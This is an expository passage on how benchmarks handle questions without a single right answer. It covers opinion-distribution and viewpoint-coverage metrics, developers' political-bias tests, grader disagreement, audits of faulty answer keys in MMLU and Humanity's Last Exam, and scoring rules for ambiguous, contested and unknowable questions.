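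*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found such exaggeration in text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. On most survey questions, the model gave a single option a probability above 99%. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, although real Democrats hold more varied opinions. Comparing only the most common answers would have made the model look highly representative of Democrats.

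### The distribution of views in a population

Santurkar and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers instead, using a dataset they built called OpinionQA. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. The researchers gave each question to a model and recorded the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B" and so on. They left out the refusal option and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

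Survey options often have an order, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". Total variation distance ignores this order. If everyone in a survey chooses "a great deal", a model that always says "a fair amount" is as far away as one that always says "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the *Wasserstein distance* $W$, which also counts how many steps the probability has to move along the scale. With $N$ options, the score for one question is

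$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

"A fair amount" is one step away from "a great deal", so it scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. "Not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

All nine models in the study matched the US public less closely than the least typical of the 60 groups did. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually helped, but only modestly.

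However, a model can get a high score by spreading probability widely, without any information about what people think. Suppose people split 40/30/20/10 over the four options. A model that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.67, while one that chooses uniformly at random scores 0.83. This may help explain why ada, a small and weak model, had the highest score for matching political moderates (0.822) and text-davinci-003 had the lowest (0.705).

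*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a similar dataset for many countries, with 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. The paper measures similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is related to KL divergence but is symmetrical and stays finite when one distribution gives an option no probability. The study tested one Anthropic model, whose answers were most similar to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

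One of its questions shows how much the choice of population matters. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. The model is about 40 percentage points from the American figure and 82 from the Russian one. A model that matched the Russian figure would be 42 points from the American one. No calculation can show which country a general-purpose chatbot should match, and Sorensen and colleagues leave that question open.

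Naming the country in the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem. In both the United States and Russia, about 31% of people said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model chose that answer 0.8% of the time by default, about 30 percentage points too low, and 73.9% of the time when told to answer as a Russian, about 43 points too high. Durmus and colleagues warn that such shifts can reflect stereotypes.

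A country's average can also hide errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% of people choose option A and one in which 20% do. A model that reverses the two figures matches the overall 50% exactly but is wrong by 60 points about each group.

Matching a distribution is most useful for predicting a population, for example when researchers try out a survey before sending it to real people. It is a poor target for advice because it would have a chatbot repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset a probe and advise against optimising models for it indiscriminately. Researchers still use such data to compare methods. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) tests its method on a version of GlobalOpinionQA with 2,088 questions and 28,763 question-country pairs.

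### Coverage of all reasonable positions

Sorensen and colleagues call the set of all reasonable answers to a question its *Overton window*, after the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A response has full coverage if it includes every answer in the window. Scoring by coverage suits a user who wants to understand a debate, and it doesn't require deciding how often each view should appear.

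To measure coverage, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 people who were representative of the US population and collected 28,992 ratings of responses by eight models. The benchmark has 60 questions, 15 on US politics and 45 on subjects such as work, religion and family. Each participant worked through three of them, in these steps:

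- They wrote a short statement of their own view.
- They rated how well each model's response represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
- They voted on whether they agreed with at least ten statements by other participants.

The researchers used the votes to sort people into opinion groups. A response covers a group's view if the group's average rating is at least 4, and its coverage is the share of groups covered. On gun control, they found six views. A response that covered only the most popular view, held by 61% of participants, and one held by 5% would have a coverage of 2/6 = 0.33. Its weighted coverage, which counts each view by the share of participants who hold it, would be 0.66.

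The models' average coverage ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. It would reach only 0.69 even if a view counted as covered when any of the eight responses represented it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues treat 1.0 as the upper limit, but nobody has shown that a response can reach it. Some people may not feel represented by a text that gives equal room to their opponents.

The cut-off also affects the result. The formal definition counts a view as covered if a majority of its holders feel represented, while the benchmark uses their average rating. If five people give ratings of 5, 5, 5, 3 and 1, most feel fully represented, but the average is 3.8, so the benchmark counts their view as missing. However, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that the ranking of models stayed stable under other cut-offs.

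Coverage and political neutrality can conflict. On the political questions, o4-mini had the highest coverage of the eight models, but it ranked as the second most slanted in an earlier study where people judged political slant. Across the responses that both studies examined, less slanted ones tended to have lower coverage (correlation −0.41). A response bland enough to avoid offending anyone may represent few people's views.

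#### Can a model replace the human raters?

New models need new ratings, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could replace the participants on the political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and predicted coverage scores. But each test replaced the ratings of only one model and kept the human ratings of the other seven, so most of the ranking could hardly change. Comparing all eight predicted scores with the eight human ones gives a rank correlation of only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, would move from seventh place with human ratings to first with predicted ratings.

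*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to present more views, then scored them on this benchmark with a model as the judge. It also introduced a modified prompt for the judge, on the grounds that the original suited answers written for a single user. The paper describes the result as an adjusted evaluation, not a replacement for the original score. Without human ratings, it is hard to tell whether a gain under the new prompt means that more people would feel represented.

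Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, use about 1,200 Reddit discussions instead of asking people for ratings. Their PluralEval method splits comments into single opinions, groups similar ones, and has a model check which groups a response expresses. Responses covered fewer of these groups when the prompt revealed what the user believed, so a test with neutral prompts may overstate how many views users see. Reddit's users are not typical of the public, and a reviewer objected that the method mostly records whether an opinion is present, not how common it is.

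The choice between scoring distribution and scoring coverage also affects whether training seems to reduce a model's diversity. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that training a model to be helpful makes its answers to a question less varied but longer, with each answer combining points that the untrained model would have spread over several. A distribution test would rate the trained model as less diverse, even though a single user may now learn about more positions.

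#### Can balance mislead?

A response that lists every position can make a weak claim look as good as a strong one. Suppose some residents oppose a car ban because they believe exhaust fumes are harmless. A coverage score gives credit for including their view, even if the response omits the evidence against it. Weighting views by popularity doesn't fix this, because a popular claim can be false.

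Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. A benchmark could go further. When measurements can test a belief, it could give credit for reporting that belief only if the response also explains what the evidence shows. It could still give full credit for reporting the view that drivers' convenience matters more than cleaner air, because measurements can't refute that view.

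### Equal treatment of opposed requests

Many users ask for help with one side of an argument and may not want a response that covers every side. In such cases, a benchmark can compare how a model handles requests for opposing sides.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains two requests for the same kind of help, such as a persuasive essay, from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses for even-handedness, meaning that both are helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence. It also graded whether the tested model acknowledges opposing views and whether it refuses to help.

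On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its responses. A model can therefore treat both sides alike while giving each user a mostly one-sided text. Such a text is reasonable if the user asked for a persuasive essay, but it would score badly on coverage.

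OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) grades each response separately. It has about 500 prompts, with five versions of each of 100 topics, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of the company's own models, looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
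- covering one side more than another without being asked to
- refusing political questions without a good reason

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was rare on neutral prompts and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero.

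OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. That figure includes responses about unrelated subjects, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

Scoring answers on equal treatment can also reward false balance. Suppose one prompt asks for evidence that car bans reduce nitrogen dioxide and another asks for evidence that they don't. If most studies support one side, a model can't accurately present equally strong evidence for both, and a grader who expects it to would penalise accurate answers. Pairs of prompts about values avoid this problem, for example one asking for an essay that puts clean air first and another asking for one that puts freedom of movement first. Two equally inaccurate essays could still count as even-handed,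 so a benchmark needs to check their facts separately.

#### Developers as their own examiners

Anthropic and OpenAI each tested their own models with prompts, criteria and a grader they had chosen. In Anthropic's test, the Claude models ran with a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) asking for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may partly reflect how the test was set up.

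Some evidence counts against simple favouritism. Two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude, and when GPT-5 graded a sample of the responses, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so others can repeat the test. But graders that follow the same instructions can agree and still miss a bias the instructions don't cover.

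Outsiders can instead test whether people perceive a slant in models' answers. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in language models' answers on contentious topics. Such results show whether the public sees the balance that developers report, but they don't prove that an answer is unfair, since an accurate answer may favour one party's claims. Both companies' tests mainly concern US politics, so neither shows how a model would treat parties in other countries, such as India.

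### Disagreement among experts and other graders

People who graded pairs of responses in a similar way for Anthropic agreed only 85% of the time, less often than the model graders did. Experts disagree too. HealthBench, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark, scores answers to health questions against criteria written by 262 physicians. To check its model grader, GPT-4.1, OpenAI had physicians judge whether responses met certain criteria. GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' judgements better than the average physician did on five of the seven themes.

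A model grader can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other without having more medical knowledge. Suppose 90% of physicians think a response gives a clear enough warning and 10% don't. Two randomly chosen physicians agree with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A grader that always gives the majority answer agrees with a random physician 90% of the time. It scores higher because it never gives the minority answer, even if the minority has a good medical reason.

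A single grader may also consider several ratings correct, because the instructions are vague or the context is missing. Most studies make graders choose one rating anyway. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose letting graders select every rating they find reasonable. They call these selections a *response set*.

Suppose 100 people rate two comments as toxic or not toxic:

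| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Find only "toxic" reasonable | 40 | 20 |
| Find only "not toxic" reasonable | 60 | 20 |
| Find both reasonable | 0 | 60 |
| Choose "toxic" if they must pick one | 40 | 40 |
| Find "toxic" reasonable | 40 | 80 |

In the second column, a third of the people who find both ratings reasonable choose "toxic" when forced to pick, which makes the forced choices identical for the two comments. But a filter that removes anything at least half of people could reasonably call toxic should remove only comment 2. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices don't contain enough information to recover the response sets unless the instructions specify what to choose when several ratings seem right.

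Whether graders give forced choices or response sets can change which model researchers pick to replace them. In the final version of their study, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the model that looked best under forced choice could perform up to 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on a toxicity task under forced choice and Mistral Small came seventh, but Mistral Small came first with response sets.

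The size of these effects is uncertain because the researchers had no response sets from people. They had people's forced choices and simulated how often someone who chose one rating would also have accepted the other. They collected both forced choices and response sets from the models, and found that models differ widely in how they choose when several ratings seem reasonable.

The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and instruct graders to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Where that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets. In their experiments, about 100 items with both forced-choice and response-set ratings were enough to estimate most of the information missing from an existing forced-choice dataset. Graders judging even-handedness should likewise be able to say when they are unsure whether two essays are equally persuasive.

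### Can models predict human disagreement?

A model that could predict how people will disagree might replace some surveys, or recognise that a question is contested before answering it. Teams in the LeWiDi-2025 competition predict both how votes split and how particular annotators will label an item. The second task is harder to pass by guessing that everyone is divided, because the system has to predict who will disagree.

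*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* found that models became worse at predicting disagreement among human annotators after reasoning training that used automatically checkable rewards, although simple step-by-step prompting helped some other models.

Records of how individual annotators labelled texts can help a system decide when to abstain. For hate speech, Khurana and colleagues trained a separate small network for each person who had labelled more than 2,000 texts, then combined the networks' predictions to estimate the crowd's opinion. Their system uses this estimate to decide when to abstain. It worked about as well as existing methods on hate speech, and better on pairs of sentences like those in ChaosNLI, where they could train on 100 votes per item. GPT-4 was not competitive in their hate speech experiments.

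Predicting what one person thinks is harder. In the coverage study, Gemini 2.5 Pro used a participant's written opinion and their ratings of other responses to predict their remaining rating, with an average error of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging the participant's other ratings gave an error of 0.70, so the model was only slightly more accurate.

Models also have trouble describing a debate as a whole. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a set of arguments. In the Reddit study, models were inaccurate at ranking opinions by popularity. A chatbot may therefore be wrong when it says what "most people think". This is a factual claim, so a grader can compare it with a survey and mark it right or wrong.

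## How should a benchmark containing such questions be built?

Most benchmarks already contain some questions with no single known answer. Their makers meant every question to have one right answer, but researchers who later rechecked the answer keys found many that didn't.

### What audits of existing benchmarks found

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, rechecked 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty, but the share varies greatly by subject. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, mostly because the answer marked correct was wrong. Other factual questions are faulty because they are ill-posed or contested. Some law questions don't specify a jurisdiction, an econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that appears nowhere, and sources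 conflict on the answer to a question about the perceived corruption of Ethiopia's political parties in 2013.

Leaving out the faulty questions changed the rankings. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first, and its score rose from 0.57 to 0.93. The rise in rank is smaller than it looks, because the 16th place comes from a leaderboard with dozens of models and the first place from a comparison of ten. Also, only 43 sound questions remained in the virology sample, so the models in joint first place, with 40 right answers (0.93), were just one answer ahead of those in fifth, with 39 (0.91).

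In professional law and formal logic, some models matched the stored answer about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models had memorised the answers during training.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked samples from 15 older benchmarks, many of which developers regarded as practically solved, to make "platinum" versions on which a perfect model could score 100%. They gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got "wrong". They replaced stored answers that were wrong and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete.

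They removed 310 of 3,062 text questions (10%) and 352 of 600 image questions (59%). One image question asks whether a baby is wearing socks, which the photograph gives no way to tell. The true shares of faulty questions may be higher, because this method misses a faulty question if every model happens to match the answer key.

On most of the 15 benchmarks, faulty questions and answer keys caused more than half of the models' apparent mistakes. But these faults had also hidden real failures. On most of the cleaned versions, no model had a perfect score. Several leading models of January 2025 failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink", where "it" means the coffee.

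*SimpleQA Verified* shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of better answer keys. Haas and colleagues cut the original 4,326 questions to 1,000, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the key, such as near-duplicates and overrepresented topics. The check for conflicting sources removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0% to 56.5%. The last step lowered the score by removing 73 questions that all the leading models answered correctly. The final score of 55.6% is close to the 55.1% on the original benchmark, even though the key is better.

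Several steps also favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. This may partly explain why GPT-4o and two newer Claude models scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower on the new version.

### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 expert-level questions. A review by FutureHouse, a research organisation, found that published literature contradicted or undermined about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

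The exam's makers respond in Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026), *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They estimate that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions. For a subset on biology, chemistry and health, several experts reviewed each question and its author could reply, and the disagreement rate was about 18%. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, when one expert's objection was enough to count a question. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an important source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed.

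Both procedures can mislead. A single objection may be mistaken, and the more reviewers a question has, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong to object. But authors have a reason to defend their questions, since the organisers offered prizes and co-authorship for accepted ones. Phan and colleagues also say that some questions draw on hands-on research that outsiders can't look up. If so, outsiders also can't tell whether the answer key is correct.

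In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and labelled 689 uncertain. Many repairs changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scores, so more than the 27% of questions accepted unchanged had correct keys. The table shows accuracy before and after the corrections for four of the tested models.

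| Model | All text questions, original | All text questions, corrected | Questions with a changed wording or answer, original | The same questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The gains imply that the correction changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of the text questions. On those questions, it also reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error from 63 to 28 points, so much of the model's apparent overconfidence came from the answer key. But on the full set, the seven models with published scores stayed in the same order, apart from one tie.

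The gains may be somewhat too large. Zhai and colleagues used answers from several leading models as evidence when they checked and repaired questions, which could bias the revised answer key towards answers that models already give. They also work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model was in the comparison, but Qwen's gain of 8.2 points was similar to the other models' gains.

Very hard benchmarks are prone to such errors because their makers select questions that models fail, and a model that correctly answers a question with a wrong key is marked as failing it. Phan and colleagues, for example, accepted only questions that leading models had failed. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models answer 80% of the sound ones correctly. Keeping only the questions marked as failed leaves 50 with a wrong key and 190 sound ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%.

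### How faulty questions limit the attainable score

If a share $\rho$ of the questions is faulty, and a perfectly informed model would match the key on a share $m$ of those, the best attainable accuracy is

$$1 - \rho\,(1 - m)$$

For MMLU, $\rho$ is about 0.065. A perfect model would score 93.5% if it never matched a faulty key, and 95.1% if it matched one time in four, as a random guess among four options would. A difference between models at 93% and 95% may therefore reflect errors in the key more than the models' ability. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, the limit would be 84.6% if every disagreement with experts meant a wrong key, but some of those experts were probably mistaken.

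The value of $m$ depends on the fault. A perfect model never matches a wrong key. If a question has two equally good answers and the key stores one of them, the model matches it half the time. If 70% of people choose one label and the benchmark stores a random person's label, the best accuracy is 70%. If a benchmark has 80 sound questions, 10 questions with two equally good answers, and 10 with a 70/30 split, a perfect model would average 80 + 5 + 7 = 92 out of 100. A score well above such a limit is a reason to check whether the model has memorised the key.

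Faulty questions also make good models look more alike. Suppose one model makes mistakes on 1% of sound questions and another on 5%. If a tenth of the answer keys are wrong, and neither model ever matches a wrong key, their measured error rates are 10.9% and 14.5%. The second model's measured rate is only about a third higher, although its error rate on sound questions is five times as high.

### Designing the benchmark step by step

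A benchmark's makers can remove such questions or include them deliberately. If they include them, they need to record what kind each question is and what would settle it. Gema and colleagues sensibly checked first whether each question was clear, then whether it had exactly one valid answer, and only then whether the stored answer was right. For questions they couldn't settle, Zhai and colleagues recorded the source of the uncertainty and the kind of expert who might resolve it.

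The makers can then decide whether to remove, rewrite or keep each question, depending on what the benchmark is for. If a law question doesn't name a jurisdiction, they should add "under US law" to test legal knowledge, or keep the wording and change the answer key to test whether a model notices missing information. Removing every doubtful question is simpler, but it changes what the benchmark covers. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions mainly in mathematics, the natural sciences and computing, where experts can check the answers reliably. Dropping their uncertain questions would remove much of the engineering and humanities material.

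Each question that remains needs a reference and a scoring rule that suit its kind.

| Kind | What would settle it | Reference | Scoring rule | When to review the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-answer | A complete list of correct answers | The list, plus a check of answers that aren't on it | Full credit for any correct answer, or F1 if the question asks for all of them | When models give plausible unlisted answers |
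| Chance | The outcome | The outcome, or the true probabilities if known | Brier or log score | On the date the outcome is due |
| Unsolved | A proof or other solution that others can check | A validator | Credit if the solution passes, a penalty if it fails | Every few months |
| Unknowable | No obtainable evidence | The reason why nobody can know, with the evidence considered | Threshold rule, with credit for the reason | When new evidence appears |
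| Contested | Evidence, but only for the factual part | A survey or a list of positions | Distance from the survey or coverage of the positions, with facts scored separately | With each new survey |
| Ill-posed | A correction or the missing detail | A description of the fault | Threshold rule, with credit for naming the fault | When a false premise could have become true |

The prompt should tell the model how the benchmark scores abstentions and wrong answers, for example by stating a confidence threshold. The standard prompt for *Humanity's Last Exam* asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score, but doesn't mention abstention or penalties. A model that guesses under such a prompt may be following the instructions.

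Every answer key should carry a date, because answers can become outdated. Some of MMLU's machine learning questions, for example, rely on knowledge that may no longer apply. Phan and colleagues plan to correct errors and add questions in HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version of their exam. Updates make scores from different months hard to compare, so benchmark makers should keep the old versions and run at least a few models on both old and new. The programs that check answers also need review, since Epoch AI had to withdraw problems whose checkers were unreliable.

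The makers should also add matched controls, such as a corrected version of each ill-posed question. They can likewise pair each ambiguous question with an unambiguous version. A model should ask for clarification about the ambiguous version and answer the other.

Before anyone compares models, the benchmark's makers should estimate the best attainable score for each kind of question, using the formula above or the scores of well-informed people. They should also publish the results for each kind before any total. A total depends on how many questions of each kind the benchmark includes, and it can hide the fact that a model that forecasts well also invents answers to unknowable questions.

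### How many annotators does a question need?

For contested questions, the reference is often a vote share. If a share $q$ of people would choose an answer and $n$ randomly chosen people vote, the standard error of the observed share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

For a true share of 70%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.21/5} = 0.20$ with 5 annotators and $\sqrt{0.21/100} = 0.05$ with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many annotators.

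| Annotators | Standard error | Chance that at least half choose the less popular answer | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 16% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.05 | less than 0.01% | practically 0 |

When people split 70–30 on a question, about a third of the time five annotators will either all agree, making the question seem uncontroversial, or mostly choose the minority answer. A model that reports exactly 70% would look inaccurate on many such questions.

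Collecting 100 votes on every question is expensive. Benchmark makers can save money by collecting votes in two rounds, with the second round covering only the questions that drew disagreement in the first. Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions split people 70/30 and everyone agrees on the rest. If ten people vote on each question, about 194 of the 200 will show some disagreement. Collecting 90 more votes on each of those 194 brings the total to about 27,500 votes instead of 100,000. A first round of five votes per question would cost less but miss about 34 of the 200.

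Benchmark makers who only want to compare the average fit of two models need far fewer votes per question, because one random vote on each of many questions is enough. They need the larger numbers to make claims about a particular question.

### Separating error from legitimate variation

More votes give a better estimate of what people choose, but they don't show whether the minority is mistaken. To find out, researchers can ask annotators for their reasons. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues did this for *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset of sentence pairs like those in ChaosNLI. Annotators explained each label they chose. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if the annotator who had chosen it no longer accepted any of their own explanations for it.

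For the woman at the loom, one annotator might explain that "sewing" loosely covers any work with thread and stand by this later, which is a difference of interpretation. Another might have misread "loom" as "sewing machine" and withdraw the label in the second round. The method works well for such slips but less well for sincere misconceptions, because someone who believes that looms are for sewing will confirm the mistake. In those cases, a dictionary or other people's judgements of the explanation can help.

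Expert questions need evidence as well as explanations. *HLE-Verified* corrects a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each token. The question asks what fraction of the drafted tokens the second model accepts if both models are the same. The original answer was "less than 1", because different hardware operations round numbers slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory. An engineer could defend the first answer for real hardware, so adding "in theory" to the question would be a better repair than changing the answer key alone.

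Even trained auditors don't always agree on which questions are faulty. Gema and colleagues measured agreement between auditors with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 1.0 for formal logic but only 0.64 for human sexuality. When such disagreement persists after discussion, "uncertain" is a more accurate label than "wrong".

### Exclude, control or keep natural questions?

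Benchmark makers can exclude questions that have no single answer, write them under controlled conditions, or collect them from real users. These strategies differ in cost, realism, and how easily developers can train a model to do well on the test without improving the model in general.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) takes the first approach. Its benchmark, SALT, has six tasks for which a program generates the question and one exact, long answer. Every part of a response is either right or wrong, so no person or model has to judge it. SimpleQA covers only short responses, and Wei and colleagues left open whether its results carry over to long ones.

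SALT's exact answer keys make small differences in confidence easier to study. In tests of more than 50 models, confidence scores could often distinguish riskier lines from safer ones, but they largely failed to identify the individual wrong item. Reasoning made answers more accurate but made confidence scores worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Faulty keys can't explain these results. But SALT can't show whether a model recognises a false premise or gives sensible odds, because none of its tasks requires either.

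The dataset by Goloburda and colleagues controls the source of uncertainty. It has 1,617 questions in 539 related sets of three. The researchers started with questions that have several answers. GPT-5 rewrote each one twice, once so that only one answer was right and once so that any one answer would do. GPT-5 then made the single-answer version ambiguous by removing a necessary detail. For example, one question names three European football cups and asks which club was the first to have won them all, and the only right answer is Juventus. Replacing the names of the cups with "those tournaments" makes the question unanswerable without clarification. People checked every question, and the researchers dropped a whole set if one of its questions failed.

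Because the three versions share a subject and format, differences between them are easier to interpret. The best way to measure confidence varied with the source of uncertainty. Methods that combine token probabilities with agreement among samples worked best when one answer was right. Token probabilities alone could do better when several answers were right, and the model's stated confidence worked well on ambiguous questions. A benchmark with only one kind of question could therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong method.

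The control is imperfect because adding a clue to single out one answer can also make a question easier or harder. Users also rarely begin a conversation with a phrase like "those tournaments". A model could learn to ask for clarification whenever a question contains "that" or "those", without detecting subtler ambiguity.

Natural questions with richer answer keys avoid this artificial wording. AmbigQA's Google queries and UQ's unanswered Stack Exchange posts reflect what people want to know, but benchmark builders can't control how difficult such questions are or why their answers are uncertain. The answer keys also take the most work to complete and maintain.

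| Strategy | Cost | Realism | Risk of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude them (SALT) | Low once the program exists | Low, and none of the six kinds appears | Fresh questions prevent memorisation, but developers can train on the same tasks |
| Control the source (Goloburda and colleagues) | Moderate, because people check every rewritten question | Moderate, with real subjects but artificial wording | Models can learn typical signs of a rewritten question |
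| Keep natural questions | High, because keys need lists, surveys or experts, and regular reviews | High | Published questions and answers can enter training data |

A private set of questions reduces the last risk, and Phan and colleagues keep one to test whether models have overfitted to the public exam. The strategies also work well together, because controlled questions can show why a model fails and natural questions show how often that failure matters in practice. If a confidence measure fails even on SALT, there is little reason to trust it on questions whose answer keys are less certain.

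### What official guidance covers

Official guidance so far gives little help with such keys. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge. NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide, AI 800-2, which advises evaluators to define their objectives before choosing benchmarks to meet them. For questions without a single answer, this means deciding whether to measure knowledge, forecasting or the ability to recognise a faulty question.

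A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, recommends statistical models that estimate how the result depends on both the AI system and the question, instead of only averaging the marks. NIST tried this method with 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that it often measured the uncertainty of a score more precisely. NIST says the method also estimates each question's difficulty. Benchmark makers could use those estimates to look for faults, since a question that strong language models miss as often as weak ones may have a wrong answer key. A question about a coin toss would show the same pattern, so someone still has to read the question to tell whether the key is wrong.

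The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) announced the first best-practice document from NAAIMES, an international network of AI institutes. The document explicitly leaves out how evaluators should build their own evaluations and interpret the results (NAAIMES, 2026).

### A six-question specimen

The miniature benchmark below has one question of each kind and a key dated 1 November 2026. The stored answers are the sort a conventional benchmark might use, and the two sets of responses are invented.

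| Question | Stored answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an animal that lives in the desert. | Camel | "Camel." | "Fennec fox." |
| An urn holds 70 red and 30 blue balls. What colour will a random draw be? | Red | "Red, for certain." | "70% red, 30% blue." |
| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? Give a proof. | Yes | "Yes", with a faulty proof | "The problem is open." |
| What did Aristotle and Alexander discuss at their first private dinner? | Unknown | "Homer's *Iliad*." | "No record survives, so nobody can know." |
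| Should a city ban cars from its centre? | Yes | "Yes, cleaner air matters most." | Explains the cases for a full ban and for no ban |
| My dog needs 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much should I give her? | Unanswerable | "50 mg." | "I don't know." |

Under the single key, a response gets 1 point if its final answer matches the stored one and 0 otherwise. Under the proposed rules, the prompt states a confidence threshold of 0.75, so a wrong answer loses 3 points and an abstention scores 0. Two questions need a different rule. The urn forecast gets its expected Brier skill score, with a 50% forecast as the baseline. The answer about cars is scored by its coverage of three positions: a full ban, a ban with exemptions and no ban.

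| Kind | Single key, A | Single key, B | Proposed rules, A | Proposed rules, B | Best attainable under the proposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance | 1 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Unsolved | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1, with a valid proof |
| Unknowable | 0 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Contested | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Ill-posed | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 |

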